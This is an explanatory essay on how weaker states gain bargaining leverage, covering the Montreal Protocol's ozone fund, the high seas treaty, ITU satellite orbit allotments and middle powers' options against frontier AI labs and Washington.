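The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then found in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used few CFCs got an extra ten years and a vague promise of help. China and India refused to sign. At a conference in London in March 1989, China proposed an international fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. China and India both argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to stop it.

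They were in a strong position because of the CFCs they might produce in the future. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, notes that they used only a small part of the world's CFCs in the late 1980s. But they had 35% of the world's population, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. Pfluger cites projections that growing use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four had kept to the original treaty.

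In June 1990 the members met in London and created the fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), it would have $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, promised at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers became members. The Chinese and Indian delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments.

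| Date | Who had joined | Size of the fund for 1991–93 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | Neither China nor India | $160 million |
| June 1991 | China | $200 million |
| End of 1992 | China and India | $240 million |

China's accession, a week before the members' next meeting, triggered the first increase, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). A British minister gave the larger figure in an answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 03 December 1992 vol 215 c302W* (1992).

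A small example, in which the number of votes plays no part, shows why the rich countries paid. Suppose the treaty is worth 100 to them if two large developing countries join and 60 if they don't, and joining costs the pair 10. The rich countries would pay up to 40 for the pair to join, and the pair would accept anything above 10, so an even split of the gain gives a payment of 25. If staying out would also cost the pair 6 in lost trade, they would accept anything above 4, and an even split would give a payment of 22.

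Pfluger thinks the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, together with the payments, led China and India to join. They wanted a deal for different reasons. China had export industries to protect and expected a fairly smooth transition, while India worried about depending on foreign chemicals and about the small, informal businesses that made up two-thirds of its users.

China and India won less than they might have. The fund pays only the extra cost of switching, which in the example would be 10 instead of 22. One reason they did not win more may be that they would have suffered from ozone damage too. An official of China's environment agency made the same point, but added that China would go on making the chemicals because the pressure to modernise was irresistible.

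The developing countries didn't get compulsory technology transfer either. India had pushed for it, but many manufacturers objected, citing their patents. Under the amended treaty, members must take every practicable step to ensure that substitutes reach developing countries on fair and favourable terms. At the London meeting, one developing country's delegate complained that rich countries had laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology but said they couldn't guarantee the transfer of safe substitutes.

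The members gave developing countries a real say over the money. An executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the fund. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. Either group can therefore block a decision, so rich countries can't exclude developing ones the way they could ignore a General Assembly resolution.

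Countries that hadn't held out also benefited. The first scale of contributions lists 23 developing countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Kenya, that owed nothing and could apply for grants. Most had joined before the fund existed. In effect, they could free ride on China and India because those two had asked for a common fund rather than two private deals.

The money came slowly, and by June 1991 the fund had received $12.7 million, less than a quarter of that year's pledges. *The phase continues*, an Indian article from the mid-1990s on India Environment Portal, complained that India had got just over $10 million towards a transition that India expected to cost the fund $2 billion. But rich countries kept renewing the fund, and its budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, including money carried over between periods, according to the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat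 reports that members have eliminated 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances they set out to phase out.

The latest round was much less generous. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Only $360 million of the total is new money. The other $335 million was left unspent in the fund, which gave donors an argument for paying less. Developing countries probably also have less bargaining power now that every country has joined, because none can offer to join in return for more money.

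Pfluger doubts that anyone could repeat the bargain. Substitutes for CFCs existed and were affordable, consumers hardly noticed the change, and since every country had to give up CFCs completely, there were no permanent quotas to dispute. These conditions kept the cost low. At the London meeting, one large contributor accepted the fund on the understanding that it would not be a precedent for other negotiations.

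### Were the other votes wasted?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the best-known sceptical answer in *Structural Conflict* (1985), arguing that poor countries wanted control as well as wealth. Their governments were too weak to protect people from sudden changes in world markets, so they preferred rules that let states rather than markets decide who got what. They lacked the economic power to impose such rules. But after 1945 the United States had helped set up organisations that gave every state a vote, and the Group used them against the economic system that America favoured.

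Krasner expected this to produce lasting conflict and few gains, because powerful countries could withhold money or leave. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 1984, partly over similar disputes about control of the world's news media. Krasner's comparison with air travel supports his argument, because every state can close its own airspace, so even small countries could bargain for routes for their national airlines without winning a vote.

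The main reply is that votes can change what governments later accept as normal. An arbitration over Libya's takeover of two American oil companies' concessions is a rare direct test of this. In 1977 the arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, had to decide which UN resolutions reflected international law. He relied on a 1962 resolution that recognised states' sovereignty over their natural resources but required them to compensate owners under international law. It had passed with 87 votes, and both rich and poor countries had supported it. He did not rely on the 1974 Charter, which had received 120 votes, because the main investing countries had opposed it.

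Parts of the failed technology code also reappeared in TRIPS, which allows governments to act against licence terms that restrict competition. Its examples include requiring a buyer to give the seller exclusive rights to any improvements and forbidding the buyer to challenge the patent. Both practices had been discussed at UNCTAD. The code was only partly responsible for their inclusion, since American and European competition law already dealt with them and governments might have thought of them anyway.

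On this evidence, Krasner was right about the period he studied, when the votes produced little money and almost no technology. The norms had some effect later, mostly where rich countries had already partly accepted them. A decade of drafting takes up much of a three-diplomat delegation's time, so the delegation has to weigh those results against what else it could do.

### The high seas treaty

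The most recent test of the Group's ideas is the high seas treaty, which governments adopted in June 2023 to protect marine life outside national waters. It took effect on 17 January 2026 and had 100 members by 23 September, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The members will hold their first conference in January 2027.

The Group wanted a share of the benefits from marine genetic resources, such as an enzyme from a deep-sea microbe that a company turns into a drug. Rich countries mainly wanted protected areas and environmental assessments. Negotiating these subjects as one package gave the Group more leverage than it had over the technology code, because protected areas bind only the countries that join and work poorly if few do.

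Researchers must announce their collecting trips in advance and put samples and genetic data in public repositories, normally within three years of starting to use them. Developed members must also pay into a special fund each year, half as much as they contribute to the treaty's ordinary budget. If they contributed $8 million to that budget, they would owe the fund another $4 million, a tiny sum compared with the ozone fund.

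The members' conference can replace this formula with, for example, a share of sales revenue. If it can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide how much is paid. With 100 members voting, 26 could block a proposal. A member that disagrees with the result can also delay its effect on itself for up to four years.

The treaty asks members to cooperate in transferring technology on favourable but mutually agreed terms, so a company that owns a deep-sea sampling robot can still refuse to share it. The treaty does not bind non-members. The United States signed in 2023 but had not ratified the treaty when it took effect, so an American company can collect a microbe from the high seas as easily as before. The pathogen-sharing talks face the same difficulty, since a company may be able to get the material without the coalition's permission.

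### Making a majority count

Before a coalition of states spends years on a text, it should work out what the powerful countries would lose by refusing to sign. They stood to lose nothing by refusing the technology code, but refusing the ozone treaty would have lost them much of the protection they were paying for, and they could estimate that loss.

Powerful states must also be unable to get the benefit without joining the treaty. American submarines could pass through straits whether or not the United States accepted the seabed rules, so linking the two subjects gave the Group less leverage than it seemed to. A coalition that wants a treaty to include a payment should tie the payment to a benefit that non-members can't get, and should ask the other side's lawyers, not its own, whether they think existing law already grants that benefit.

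Countries differ greatly in this kind of leverage. If Haiti had stayed out of the ozone treaty, nobody would have raised the fund by $40 million. Small countries therefore have to persuade the large ones to hold out for something that every member can use. In return, they can support the large countries' proposals, which makes the large countries less likely to be blamed alone for a deadlock.

Finally, countries should negotiate the payment before they join. China joined only after the London meeting had settled the fund's size and rules, and India waited longer still. The London amendments also gave developing countries some leverage after joining by linking their ability to meet their obligations to whether the promised money and technology arrived. A country that hasn't received the promised help can cite that clause, but it must still persuade the other members that the shortfall caused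 its delay.

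## Reserving a share by rule: radio spectrum and satellite orbits

Developing countries gained almost no technology through votes in the General Assembly, but they won a treaty right in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the world's use of radio. In 1988 its members agreed to reserve every member state a place in orbit for a communications satellite. Few states have used theirs, and the satellite business has since moved largely to orbits with no reserved places.

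### Why satellites need separate places

A satellite about 35,800 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so from the ground it seems to stand still and a fixed dish can point at it permanently. If two satellites in this geostationary orbit use the same frequencies to reach the same area, they have to be far enough apart for a dish to pick out one of them.

The necessary distance between satellites depends mostly on the size of the ground dish. The width of the dish's beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At 4 GHz the wavelength is 7.5 cm, so a 5.5-metre dish has a beam about one degree wide, and a one-metre dish has one more than five degrees wide. With satellites two degrees apart, the orbit has room for 180. *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*, in the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy,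 points out that the positions above land are the most valuable.

ITU's usual rule is first come, first served. A government tells ITU which orbital position and frequencies it plans to use, and governments that file later must avoid interfering with that use or get the first government's agreement. In the 1970s only a few countries could build and launch a satellite, so poorer countries expected the best positions to be taken by the time they could afford one.

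### The Bogotá Declaration

On 3 December 1976 Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their own territory. Brazil attended as an observer. The *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), which JAXA reproduces, calls the orbit a natural resource. Other countries' satellites could pass through, but would need permission to stay. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* records that the equatorial states saw the claim as a counterweight to countries already taking over the orbit in practice.

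The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim any part of space, and the equatorial states had no way to remove satellites from the orbit they claimed. They entered a formal reservation at an ITU conference in 1977, but other governments never took their claim seriously, according to Oberst's *Equitable Access To Space* (2002). Colombia was still repeating the claim in 2015, when the United States and 16 other countries again refused to recognise it.

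Developing countries that are not on the equator, such as India and Nigeria, would also have gained nothing from the claim. They would have had to ask Colombia or Kenya for an orbital position instead of competing with the United States for one.

### An allotment for every state

A reserved share for everyone was a much better demand for building a coalition. It also had a precedent in the 1977 conference, which had given countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific orbital positions and channels for television satellites before any such service existed. In 1979 ITU's members called for a conference to guarantee every country fair access to the orbit. It met in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988.

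Developing countries wanted to share out the main frequency bands for communications satellites. The United States and other countries with satellites wanted to keep allocating them first come, first served. The 1985 session settled on a compromise that kept the existing rule in the busy bands and reserved shares in neighbouring bands that few satellites used.

According to ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020), each national allotment contains:

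- one position in the geostationary orbit
- 800 MHz of bandwidth for sending signals up and 800 MHz for sending them down, of which 300 MHz is in a lower band (around 4 and 7 GHz) and 500 MHz in a higher one (around 11 and 13 GHz)
- coverage of the state's own territory only

The stated aim is to "guarantee in practice" fair access for all countries.

The space powers had refused the technology code, but they agreed to this partly because their own satellites depended on other countries respecting the ITU register, which gave them something to lose by walking out. They also gave up very little, since they hardly used the bands in question.

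### How many allotments became satellites

To use its allotment, a state must convert it into an assignment, a detailed plan for a particular satellite network. It must settle any interference with other countries and have a satellite in position within eight years. If it misses the deadline, it gets the original allotment back.

The tables in ITU (2023) show how many of roughly 230 allotments their holders had converted after 35 years:

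| Band | Converted | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9 | France (6), Bulgaria, Israel, Romania |
| Higher | 15 | France (5), Spain (2), Bulgaria, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Sweden, United States |

These figures are upper limits on the number of satellites, because a converted allotment is still only a plan. All of France's converted allotments, most of them for its overseas territories, are at the same position, so one satellite could serve them all. None of the ten states belongs to the Group of 77, though Mexico and Romania once did. No African state had converted an allotment, nor had any of the countries that met in Bogotá.

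Counting only conversions understates how much developing countries use these bands, because a state can also apply for an additional system while keeping its allotment. The system may cover other countries if they agree. India had 11 of these networks across the two bands, and Brazil, Laos, Venezuela and Vietnam also had some. Côte d'Ivoire had filed for RASCOM, an organisation through which African states share satellites. But of the 126 networks registered in the higher band, France and Russia together had 47, including those they filed for international satellite organisations.

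The main obstacle to using a reserved position is money. Bolivia paid about $300 million for a satellite launched in 2013, and Bangladesh about $250 million for one launched in 2018. Bangladesh also paid Intersputnik, a Russian-based organisation, around $28 million to use one of its positions for 15 years. Bangladesh had a reserved position of its own, but it is more than 40 degrees east of the country and comes with national coverage only, and Bangladesh hoped to sell capacity to its neighbours.

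The reserved frequencies have also become less useful over time. ITU's engineers designed the plan for dishes 5.5 metres wide in the lower band and 2.7 metres in the higher one. Customers now expect much smaller dishes, whose wide beams would pick up signals from neighbouring satellites.

### Tonga's filings

Tonga made more money by claiming orbital positions under the first come, first served rules than from its reserved allotment. In 1988 its government approved a company, Tongasat, to file for positions, and in 1990 Tonga claimed sixteen of the best unoccupied ones between Asia and America. The country had about 100,000 people and no satellites. Intelsat, which then ran most international satellite links, protested. Tonga gave up most of the claims but kept some to rent out.

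A state that files for an orbital position has to put a satellite there by a deadline. By 2003 Tongasat had bought an ageing satellite, renamed it Esiafi-1 and moved it to 70 degrees east. According to Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003), doubters could point to its age as a sign that it was only there to hold the position. Lawyers call filings with no real project behind them "paper satellites", and *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* uses Tongasat as one of its main cases. The ITU now cancels filings if a government doesn't provide evidence of a real project.

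In 2014 Tonga's cabinet agreed to lease two positions to APT, a Hong Kong satellite company. A minister told parliament that the lease would bring in $1.2 million a year after the first year and about $35 million over 25 years, according to the news site Matangi Tonga. A $250 million satellite that lasts 15 years costs nearly $17 million a year, so Tonga's rent of about $600,000 a year for each position was around 4% of the cost of putting a satellite there. Bangladesh's rent came to about 11% of the price of its satellite. On these figures, a free position is a small part of what a country needs to operate a satellite.

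Tonga still makes satellite filings for foreign companies. In October 2023 SpaceX used it to file for a network of 29,988 satellites, as de Selding (2023) reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*.

### Shares that wore away

A reserved share is useful only if other satellites don't interfere with it too much. Under the old rules, a state had four months to comment on a new network that would degrade its allotment. If it didn't, the applicant could ask the ITU to send a reminder, and after another 30 days the ITU treated silence as consent. A ministry with one overworked radio engineer could lose its protection by missing the deadlines.

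The plan's designers meant each allotment's signal to be about 126 times as strong as the interference from other satellites. In 2023 most allotments were still near or above that level. But at the worst point in Malawi's higher band, the interference would have been eight times as strong as the signal.

Damage to the television shares was more common. In 2000, interference with Uganda's share was less than half the permitted level. By May 2023, it was up to 170 times the permitted level.

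In 2019 ITU's members let states with badly degraded television shares apply for new ones. Of the 55 eligible countries, 45 applied and 41 succeeded. The 2023 conference added their new shares to the plan. Uganda's new share is at a different orbital position, and the interference at its worst point is about three times the permitted level.

The 2019 conference also created an easier procedure for states that want to use their communications allotments with different technical features, alone or as a group. By March 2025 no state had applied for it, according to ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). The procedure is useful only to a government that is planning a satellite, whereas under the television remedy governments only had to file for a better right.

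In 2023 members also stopped treating a country's silence as consent to serious degradation of its allotment. An operator whose network would badly affect Malawi's allotment, for example, now needs Malawi's explicit agreement. Malawi may never launch a satellite, but it could ask for cheap capacity in return for agreeing.

### Krasner and the choice of rule

Stephen Krasner, who had argued that the Group of 77's votes would win it little, turned to radio in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that the real conflict was over which of several efficient rules to choose, whereas many scholars explained international rules as solutions to problems that leave everyone worse off, such as interference. He called this conflict life on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. He thought power and interests decided which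 of these outcomes prevailed.

Suppose an orbit has 20 places. First come, first served gives the space powers 18 and everyone else 2, while a reservation rule gives the space powers 12 and everyone else 8. Both rules prevent interference, and both sides prefer either one to having no rule, so their shared interest in avoiding interference doesn't determine which one they will choose. Krasner argues that the stronger side gets the rule it prefers.

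The allotments are hard to explain with this argument because the countries with nearly all the satellites accepted a reservation they had opposed. Krasner's defenders can reply that the space powers kept the valuable bands and gave away spare ones. The 2023 decisions are harder to explain this way, because operators were by then competing for the reserved bands, yet members strengthened the protection for states that had never used them. Almost any outcome would fit the theory if a small state's ability to cause interference, or its vote at the ITU, also counted as power.

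The allotments can also leave both sides short of the frontier. If six of the eight reserved places in the example stay empty, only 14 are in use, and both sides could gain if the holders rented out the empty ones. The ITU's plan makes this difficult by limiting each allotment to its holder's territory. Additional systems fill some of the gaps, but the holders don't get rent from them.

### Low orbit

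SpaceX's Starlink and similar networks fly a few hundred kilometres up, where a satellite circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and passes out of any one country's sight within minutes. A country would need hundreds of satellites for continuous service, so reserving a position for a single satellite would be useless. Low-orbit networks register first come, first served, and nobody has a reserved share. On 25 November 2026 a single national regulator, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), approved a million satellites for SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit (Jewett 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*).

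The allotments still matter to low-orbit networks because low-orbit and geostationary satellites share frequencies. Since 2000, the ITU has limited the total power that a low-orbit network may send towards a dish pointing at a geostationary satellite. SpaceX argues that the limits are outdated and waste spectrum. Geostationary operators such as SES and Viasat opposed SpaceX before the FCC, according to SatNews' *SpaceX and GSO Giants Clash Over FCC Spectrum Sharing Rules* (2026).

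The 2023 conference refused to put the limits on the agenda for 2027. It invited technical studies "without any regulatory consequences". Communications Daily's *Satellite EPFD Fight Expected Before FCC and During WRC27 Prep* (2024) reported that the two sides already disagreed about what this meant. In 2026, after SpaceX asked for a review, the FCC replaced the limits for service in the United States.

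In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, Kane and Scherer (2026) argue that the United States should push for new limits when ITU members meet in Shanghai in October and November 2027. They expect resistance from China, the host, and perhaps from European countries. They say the ITU rule matters, even though it doesn't bind governments at home, because many countries copy it into their own law. Runway Girl Network, a trade publication, expects the 2027 conference to consider only an agenda item for a possible change in 2031. Clark (2026) reports in *NTIA Touts Efforts to Court Foreign Regulators for 2027 World Radiocommunications Summit* that the US government has been courting foreign regulators in preparation.

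Small countries may not be able to count on the geostationary operators as allies. Alta Grove's *Argentina's regulator, Amazon Leo and the FCC on easing restrictions* notes that SES now sells a combined service with Starlink and has merged with Intelsat, which had not opposed studying the limits. Viasat's *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026) still argues that all nations must share orbits and spectrum fairly, but Viasat is also defending its own business.

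Developing countries have reasons to vote either way. Looser limits would probably give their citizens faster connections from low orbit, but could expose their allotments to more interference. Since most of the allotments are idle, they would probably do best to trade their agreement to looser limits for something usable, such as guaranteed capacity for schools and clinics. They can also set conditions when an operator applies for a licence to serve their territory.

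### Signs of an empty right

A reserved share is much easier to win before a resource is crowded. In 1988 a single conference created allotments for every member. Seven countries without one, including Serbia, Georgia and South Sudan, applied after 2019, and every position they proposed conflicted with someone else's plans. Members had to adopt special measures to fit them in, and by March 2025 seven more countries, including Eritrea and Timor-Leste, still had no allotment.

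Whether the share is an orbital position, computing capacity or access to an AI model, these are signs that it will be worth little:

- Using it costs many times more than the right itself would fetch, and nobody has promised the money.
- The holder can't rent it out, sell it or combine it with a neighbour's.
- It describes a particular technology, and no one has the job of updating it.
- The holder can lose its protection by failing to answer a letter.
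- The powerful side gave it up easily because it was planning to grow somewhere else.
- Years later, holders apply for better rights but never for help in using the ones they have.

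## Taking stock of leverage over frontier AI labs

Weak bargainers control several things that frontier labs need, including the machines that print advanced chips. But many of the governments that control the scarcest of these things have signed AI agreements with the United States since December 2025, and no US ally seems to have threatened to withhold them from the labs. Countries use their other sources of leverage to varying degrees. Many already use open-weight models, for example, but nobody seems to have organised joint buying across borders.

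### Chip-making machines, sites and markets

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes this as a source of leverage for the Netherlands. Japanese and South Korean companies supply memory chips, wafers and production equipment that the American industry also depends on.

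Nobody could replace these inputs within a year, but withholding them would hurt the labs slowly. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors, would go on using the ones it has. The labs would feel the effect a year or two later, when planned factories failed to open. Withholding memory would hurt them sooner, because every new AI processor needs it. The United States could also retaliate in kind, since ASML makes the light source for its machines in San Diego.

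So far the Dutch government has used its control over ASML mostly on Washington's behalf. It has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, largely because the United States asked it not to. China has used similar leverage against the United States, retaliating in the tariff war that began in 2025 by using its near-monopolies over several critical minerals, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Washington lowered some tariffs that autumn in return for a pause in China's newest restrictions. But China is not a weak bargainer, and it could bear retaliation that the Netherlands couldn't.

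Brookings advises middle powers (rich or large countries without a frontier lab) not to use their chip supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, would use them only to stop Washington from blocking chip sales to an allied AI project. He expects Nvidia, which needs these supplies more directly than the US government does, to lobby for the allies. The demand is modest, so it has a better chance than most. But Leicht calls it a highly risky bet, partly because allies who used their best leverage to protect the project couldn't also use it to win access to American models.

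Sites and energy for data centres are easier to replace, because a lab that one Gulf state turns away can build in another, or in Norway or Texas. Countries have gained more by offering these resources individually than by threatening as a group to withhold them. The United Arab Emirates had money to buy chips and power to run them, and Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, credits the country with getting Washington to drop a rule that capped its chip imports.

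A large market is harder for suppliers to replace, and Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how American technology companies behave. However, a supplier's home government can retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. About three dozen countries have since signed a US declaration, the AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory that later wants to use its market rules as leverage will have to explain how they fit with that commitment.

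### Text for training, and the authors who won money

Authors have won more money from a frontier lab than any group of governments. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, which had downloaded pirated copies of books to train its models. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. By the time a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91% of the books (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

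The three authors didn't need to recruit the others, because an American class action includes everyone in the group the court defines unless they opt out. The defendant also can't settle the group's claims without a judge's approval. These rules prevent most of the free riding and side deals that trouble coalitions of governments.

The law also let the authors threaten damages far larger than their losses. Courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone knowingly copies without permission, so the case could have cost Anthropic anything from about $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement was about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

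Authors probably can't win a similar payment from a lab that buys its books. The first judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic was wrong to take them from pirate sites. At $20 a copy, all 482,000 books would cost under $10 million. Other courts may take a stricter view of training, but on Alsup's reasoning the authors were paid for Anthropic's past conduct and have little to withhold in future.

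News publishers have something more lasting to sell, because a chatbot that answers questions about today's events needs today's articles. But several of the largest made their own deals before any collective scheme existed. Axel Springer signed with OpenAI in 2023, and the *Financial Times* and News Corp followed in 2024, News Corp reportedly for $250 million over five years. Danish publishers organised a joint negotiating body. In September 2025 a group of American internet companies launched a collective licence, modelled on the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. Such a scheme mostly helps small publishers, which labs would not otherwise negotiate with, and it would have had more bargaining power if the large publishers had waited.

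### How Pax Silica ties the holders to Washington

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Several signatories hold the inputs described above.

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce one another's policies on sensitive technologies. The declaration neither guarantees access nor requires notice before withdrawing it. Britain and Japan had been members for six months when the June order cut off their access to Anthropic's models, along with everyone else's.

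The EU signed at an odd time. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, eleven days after the Commission objected to the order and six days before access began to return. China, by contrast, had held out for the ozone fund until other governments agreed on its size. The Commission could have asked for a notice period before signing, but France opposed joining at all, so the EU may have been too divided to bargain well.

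In November 2026 ten countries went further in the San Francisco Declaration, which treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The signatories include South Korea, Japan, Qatar and the Emirates, and Washington expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week, as 박 (2026) reported in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* on the Korean site iNews24. The signatories promise to work harder to keep sensitive AI technology away from hostile states. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) mentions five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions.

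None of this legally stops South Korea from withholding memory chips from American buyers. But if it tried, it would be breaking up a partnership it had just joined and would risk losing its place in shared investment projects. It will have even more to lose if the State Department sends the letter it drafted in August, which warns signatories against joining competing initiatives.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

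Any government can download an open-weight model without joining a coalition or asking permission. The best of these models are a few months behind the frontier and much cheaper, and many people use them. Alibaba's AI had become the most downloaded in the world by August, according to Fortune's *US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026), although downloads are a rough guide to use. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, who expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models at the margin as more governments seek independence in AI.

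How much this helps in a negotiation depends on how much value the buyer loses by using the lagging model. Suppose a ministry values a year's use of a frontier model at £10 million. An open-weight model would be worth £8 million to it and cost £3 million to run, for a net value of £5 million. The ministry will then pay at most £5 million for the frontier model, since at any higher price it would do better to switch. If both models improve, so that the frontier model is worth £14 million and the open one £9 million at the same running cost, the most the lab can charge rises to £8 million, even though the ministry's fallback has improved by £1 million.

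Open-weight models are more dependable as insurance. If Washington cuts the ministry off, the ministry keeps £5 million of value instead of nothing, provided it already has an open-weight model running on computers it can use.

The main doubt is whether Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models. Reuters has reported that Beijing is weighing limits on overseas access to some of them. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes the contrast with Beijing's sales pitch. The models may also get harder to make. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, Kimi K3's release intensified an argument in Washington over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, meaning trained their own on the output of better ones. Leicht points out that if American labs keep their strongest models to themselves, followers will have nothing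 to distil and may not even know what they are trying to match.

A coalition can reduce the first risk by supporting a developer of its own. Leicht suggests in *Import Imperatives* that European allies could jointly keep a company such as France's Mistral going as a fallback in case they are cut off. They could also share the cost of testing Chinese models for hidden weaknesses, which few ministries could do alone.

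### A joint frontier model

The most ambitious alternative is for allies to build a frontier model themselves. Leicht estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years. He is confident only of the order of magnitude for the chips, but his breakdown gives an idea of where the money would go:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
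| Political support, such as help with energy bills and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they would give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents at the start | $3 billion |

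He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. They would pay roughly half a percent of their combined national income each year, which is affordable but far more than anything they have planned. The EU's programme of AI "gigafactories" has up to €10 billion in public money.

The chips would come from Nvidia, an American company, so Washington could stop the project before it started. It could also split the members with separate deals, and Leicht gives the example of offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. A few such deals could end the project, because it would need most of its members for money, sites or protection against American pressure. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably even without such offers. His remedy, similar to the deposits described earlier, is for members to irrevocably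 commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure, and to lose their shares in the resulting company if they leave early.

Leicht admits that none of this will happen, but insists that a cheaper version is pointless. If Washington restricts access to frontier models, a model a few months behind won't help, and if it doesn't, importing American models is better. This seems too stark, because the June episode fell between these two cases. Washington restricted access for under three weeks and then lifted the restrictions. A slightly weaker allied model would have kept hospitals and ministries working in the meantime, which is much the same reason he gives for keeping Mistral as a fallback.

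Brookings proposes a narrower effort for robots, factories and critical infrastructure, which it thinks would still cost several hundred billion dollars. Members would get access in proportion to what they contribute, and a supermajority would decide on major spending so that no single member could block it. The effort would begin with Japan's Noetra project, whose first major model is due around 2028.

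### Buying as one customer

Several labs have offered governments their products for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to provide US federal agencies with a year of service for $1, and Google charged 47 cents an agency. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the whole US government, arranged the deals, which makes the labs' home government the clearest example of a pooled buyer of frontier AI. OpenAI also gave users in India a year of free access to one of its paid plans, starting in November 2025.

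A buying group could do more about the price that follows a $1 offer than about the offer itself. Suppose a ministry with 20,000 staff gets a free year and then pays £15 a month per person, while a rival charges £10. Switching would save £1.2 million a year but cost £5 million in retraining and rewritten software, so over three years the ministry does better to stay. It then pays £3.6 million more than the rival would have charged over those three years, having saved £2.4 million in the free year. Before any member accepts a free year, a group could insist on a cap on later prices and on data formats that work with other companies' models.

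No group of governments seems to buy access to frontier models as a single customer. Chatham House recommends common procurement standards as a way to bargain collectively with AI companies. Brookings wants governments in Europe, Japan and South Korea to commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories, and to open their tenders to one another's suppliers. In June 2026 the EU proposed non-price criteria that public bodies could apply when they buy cloud and AI systems, but Brookings doubts that the proposal would change much as drafted.

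Other buying groups earned discounts by promising volume, which nobody has yet promised AI labs. Even with that promise, a group would get little off the price while labs' costs rise in line with use. It might do better to ask for guaranteed computing capacity. Leicht compares the danger of a supply squeeze to OPEC, because a lab that is short of computers can serve someone else first and customers can't stockpile AI. A large multi-year order gives the lab a reason to reserve capacity for the buyers.

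### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* records that the United States had already made its opposition clear at the Security Council.

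Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. They can discuss AI safety, shortages of skills and computers in developing countries, and how national rules fit together, but they can't bind a lab or its home government. Because the United States loses nothing by staying away, they are in the same position as the Group of 77 was with the technology code. China launched a rival forum the same month, an AI cooperation organisation with 29 founding members.

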